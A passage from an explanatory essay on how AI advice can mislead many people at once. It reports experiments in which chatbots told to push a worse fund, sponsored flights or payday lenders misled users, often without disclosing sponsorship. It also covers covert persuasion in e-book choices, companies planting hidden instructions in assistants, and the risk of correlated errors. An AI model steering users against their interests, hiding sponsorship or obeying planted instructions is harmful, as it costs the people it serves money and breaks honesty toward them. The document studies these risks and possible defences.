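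Someone who invests all 100 units in the first fund has 98 left after the purchase fee and keeps 91% of whatever that grows to, which is 89.2 units before any growth. In the second fund, she has 94 left and keeps 97%, or 91.2 units, so the second fund is better for her whatever the market does. For someone who invests 45 units, the first fund is better, by 39.1 units to 37.8. The two funds are equal at about 67 units. People who invested more than that had an easier decision, perhaps because they could find the right fund just by looking for the lower percentage fee.

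The researchers told a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini to promote one of the two funds, chosen at random. It had information about the fees and how much the participant was investing. When they asked the same model a neutral question in a separate test, it identified the better fund 99% of the time, so its bad advice did not come from an inability to tell which fund was better. The researchers introduced one version of the chatbot neutrally and presented another as coming from the participant's bank. Other participants talked to a person who earned a commission if the participant picked a particular fund.

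| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Bank's chatbot | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Ordinary participant | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Professional financial adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Without advice, 63.7% chose the better fund, so the neutral chatbot's bad advice caused about 29 extra bad choices per 100 people. At that rate, a chatbot that accidentally gave bad advice to 5% of 10,000 investors would cause about 150 extra bad choices. If a company made it promote the worse fund to all 10,000, it would cause about 2,900.

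The professional advisers did almost as much damage as the chatbots, and the difference could be due to chance, since only 200 investors talked to a professional. Chatbots may be more dangerous mainly because they cost so little to run. A bank that wanted to mislead a million customers would need many human advisers, some of whom might refuse or talk to a journalist.

Telling participants about the bank's interest didn't help, but the warning was not very useful. Participants knew that someone else's bonus depended on their choice, but not which fund would earn it, so they had reason to be suspicious but didn't know which way to correct. The stakes were also low. The worse fund cost someone who invested everything about 6 pence on average, so a careful person might reasonably have decided that the fees weren't worth studying.

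Greubel and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act generally requires companies to tell people that they are talking to an AI, but not whose interests it serves. They suggest that firms should not recommend a product that leaves the customer worse off in every outcome, unless they record a reason specific to that customer. This rule would reduce the share of bad recommendations before investors see them, so it wouldn't depend on investors noticing which ones are bad. But it would catch only the clearest cases, because most bad financial products are better than the alternatives in at least some circumstances.

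### Sponsored and planted recommendations

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google extended ads to its AI Overviews on desktop computers in May 2025 and that OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in January 2026. An ad beside an answer is not a bad recommendation, but the worry is that sponsors could also influence the answer itself.

Many language models will recommend a more expensive option when a company encourages them to. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, had 23 models act as a flight-booking assistant for a company that earned commission from certain airlines. The instructions encouraged the models to favor those airlines but didn't require it. Each model had to recommend either a sponsored flight or a similar one at little more than half the price. Eighteen of the 23 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time.

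The rates ranged from 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus, so this behavior seems to depend on how a developer trains its model. On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight 64% of the time to users who seemed well off and 49% of the time to users who seemed poor. They also often failed to mention the sponsorship. Newer models have since replaced these and may behave differently.

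Maier, Sopa and their team repeated the experiment with ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, and two older OpenAI models. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rate fell to 1.0%, and for the OpenAI models it fell from 53% to zero. Asking for a table is an easy and effective defense, but it only helps people who already suspect they need protection.

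Comparing prices also can't protect someone from a product she shouldn't buy at all. In another test, a user described being in financial trouble to an assistant whose sponsors were payday lenders. The two OpenAI models promoted a lender in all 200 trials, and the open-weight models did so in 96% of theirs. The researchers counted promotions by searching the replies for lenders' names and related phrases, so the figures include a few replies that warned against the loans.

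These tests measure how often models make such recommendations, but not how often people follow them. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested this with 2,012 regular e-book readers, who each chose a book to keep. The researchers secretly picked a fifth of the catalog at random as "sponsored", so someone who ignored the promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

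| How the site promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Correctly identified the promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Near the top of search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First in a chatbot's list, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade people | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade people without their noticing | 40.7% | 9.5% |

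(The last column gives people who noticed nothing a score of zero.)

Putting a book first made little difference, but arguing for it changed about half of the choices that would otherwise have gone to other books. This suggests that a recommendation in conversation influences choices much more than prominent placement on the page does.

The labels are a better test of disclosure than the Bayreuth warning because they showed exactly which books were sponsored. The drop from 61.2% to 55.5% could still be due to chance. The secretive chatbot was harder to detect but also less persuasive, so a company that wants to hide its influence may have to give up some of that influence.

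None of this shows that the readers were harmed. The researchers picked the sponsored books at random, so these were no worse than the others on average. When offered a dollar in exchange for their book, participants who had talked to a persuasive chatbot kept the book about as often as those who had used the search engine. After learning about the sponsorship, only about 5 in 100 switched to the money. The experiment shows that a chatbot can steer people toward whatever a company chooses, and in the Bayreuth experiment this worked even when the product was worse.

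Outsiders can also corrupt an assistant's recommendations without the knowledge of the company that runs it. In February, Microsoft (2026) reported that companies were trying to plant hidden instructions in AI assistants to make them favor the companies' products. Its researchers found more than 50 different instructions from 31 companies in 14 industries. These counts of attempts don't show how often the attempts worked or whether anyone bought anything as a result. Planted recommendations would be hard to include in an estimate of harm, because an error rate that a developer measures before release doesn't reflect instructions that someone else adds later.

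### One mistake given to many people

The formula gives an average, which can hide a large risk. Suppose 1,000 doctors must each decide how to treat the same rare condition, and each has a 5% chance of getting it wrong. If their mistakes are independent, about 50 will get it wrong, and the number will be between 36 and 64 about 95% of the time. Now suppose they all follow one AI system that has a 5% chance of being wrong about the condition. The average is still 50 mistakes, but there is a 95% chance of none and a 5% chance of 1,000.

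A health service can plan for 50 mistakes a year, but a thousand at once could overwhelm it, especially if the treatment for the resulting harm is in short supply.

Shared mistakes also weaken the usual ways of catching errors. If three reviewers are each wrong 10% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be wrong only 2.8% of the time. If all three copy the same system, and it is wrong 10% of the time, the majority will be too, so the second and third reviewers add nothing. As *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) explains, a majority vote improves on individual judgment only if people do better than chance and their errors aren't highly correlated.

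Even a small correlation matters in a large group. When N people estimate a quantity and the correlation between any two people's errors is r, their average is only as reliable as that of a smaller number of independent people:

effective number of people = N / (1 + (N − 1) × r)

With a correlation of r = 0.1, 1,000 people are equivalent to about 10 independent ones. Adding another million would barely increase this effective number, because it cannot exceed 1 / r, or 10.

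*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) applies this reasoning to people who consult language models before making forecasts. If everyone relied on the same three to five major models, even a large crowd would have only about three to five independent opinions, and fewer if the models make similar mistakes. The problem is this severe only if the models have the same biases and people adopt them. If the models' biases differed, people could get a different view by switching to another model.

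The second condition is only partly true. People don't follow every recommendation, and their disagreement preserves some variety. In the Bayreuth experiment, bad recommendations changed 45% of the choices that people would otherwise have got right, so more than half of those choices stayed right. But a majority can end up wrong even if most people keep their original answers. If 60% of people have the right answer and bad advice changes the minds of a quarter of them, only 45% are still right. In *Right, No Matter Why* (2023), a study of health questions, whenever most participants started with the correct answer, most had the wrong one after an AI contradicted it. Age, education and familiarity with the subject didn't predict who would change their minds, so a group with a mix of backgrounds might be no safer.

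Human mistakes aren't fully independent. Doctors read the same textbooks, and investors follow the same rumors. Most people who get the bat-and-ball problem wrong give the same wrong answer. An AI system can make this worse by giving the same answer, within days, to people who would otherwise have had little in common.

A shared mistake has the advantage that a single repair can fix it everywhere. When Allegheny County discovered the fault in its child-welfare tool, it didn't have to retrain each member of staff. But someone has to notice the mistake first, and a common way to find mistakes is to look for people whose decisions differ from everyone else's. If nearly every office has followed the same bad recommendation, this method may flag an office that decided correctly.
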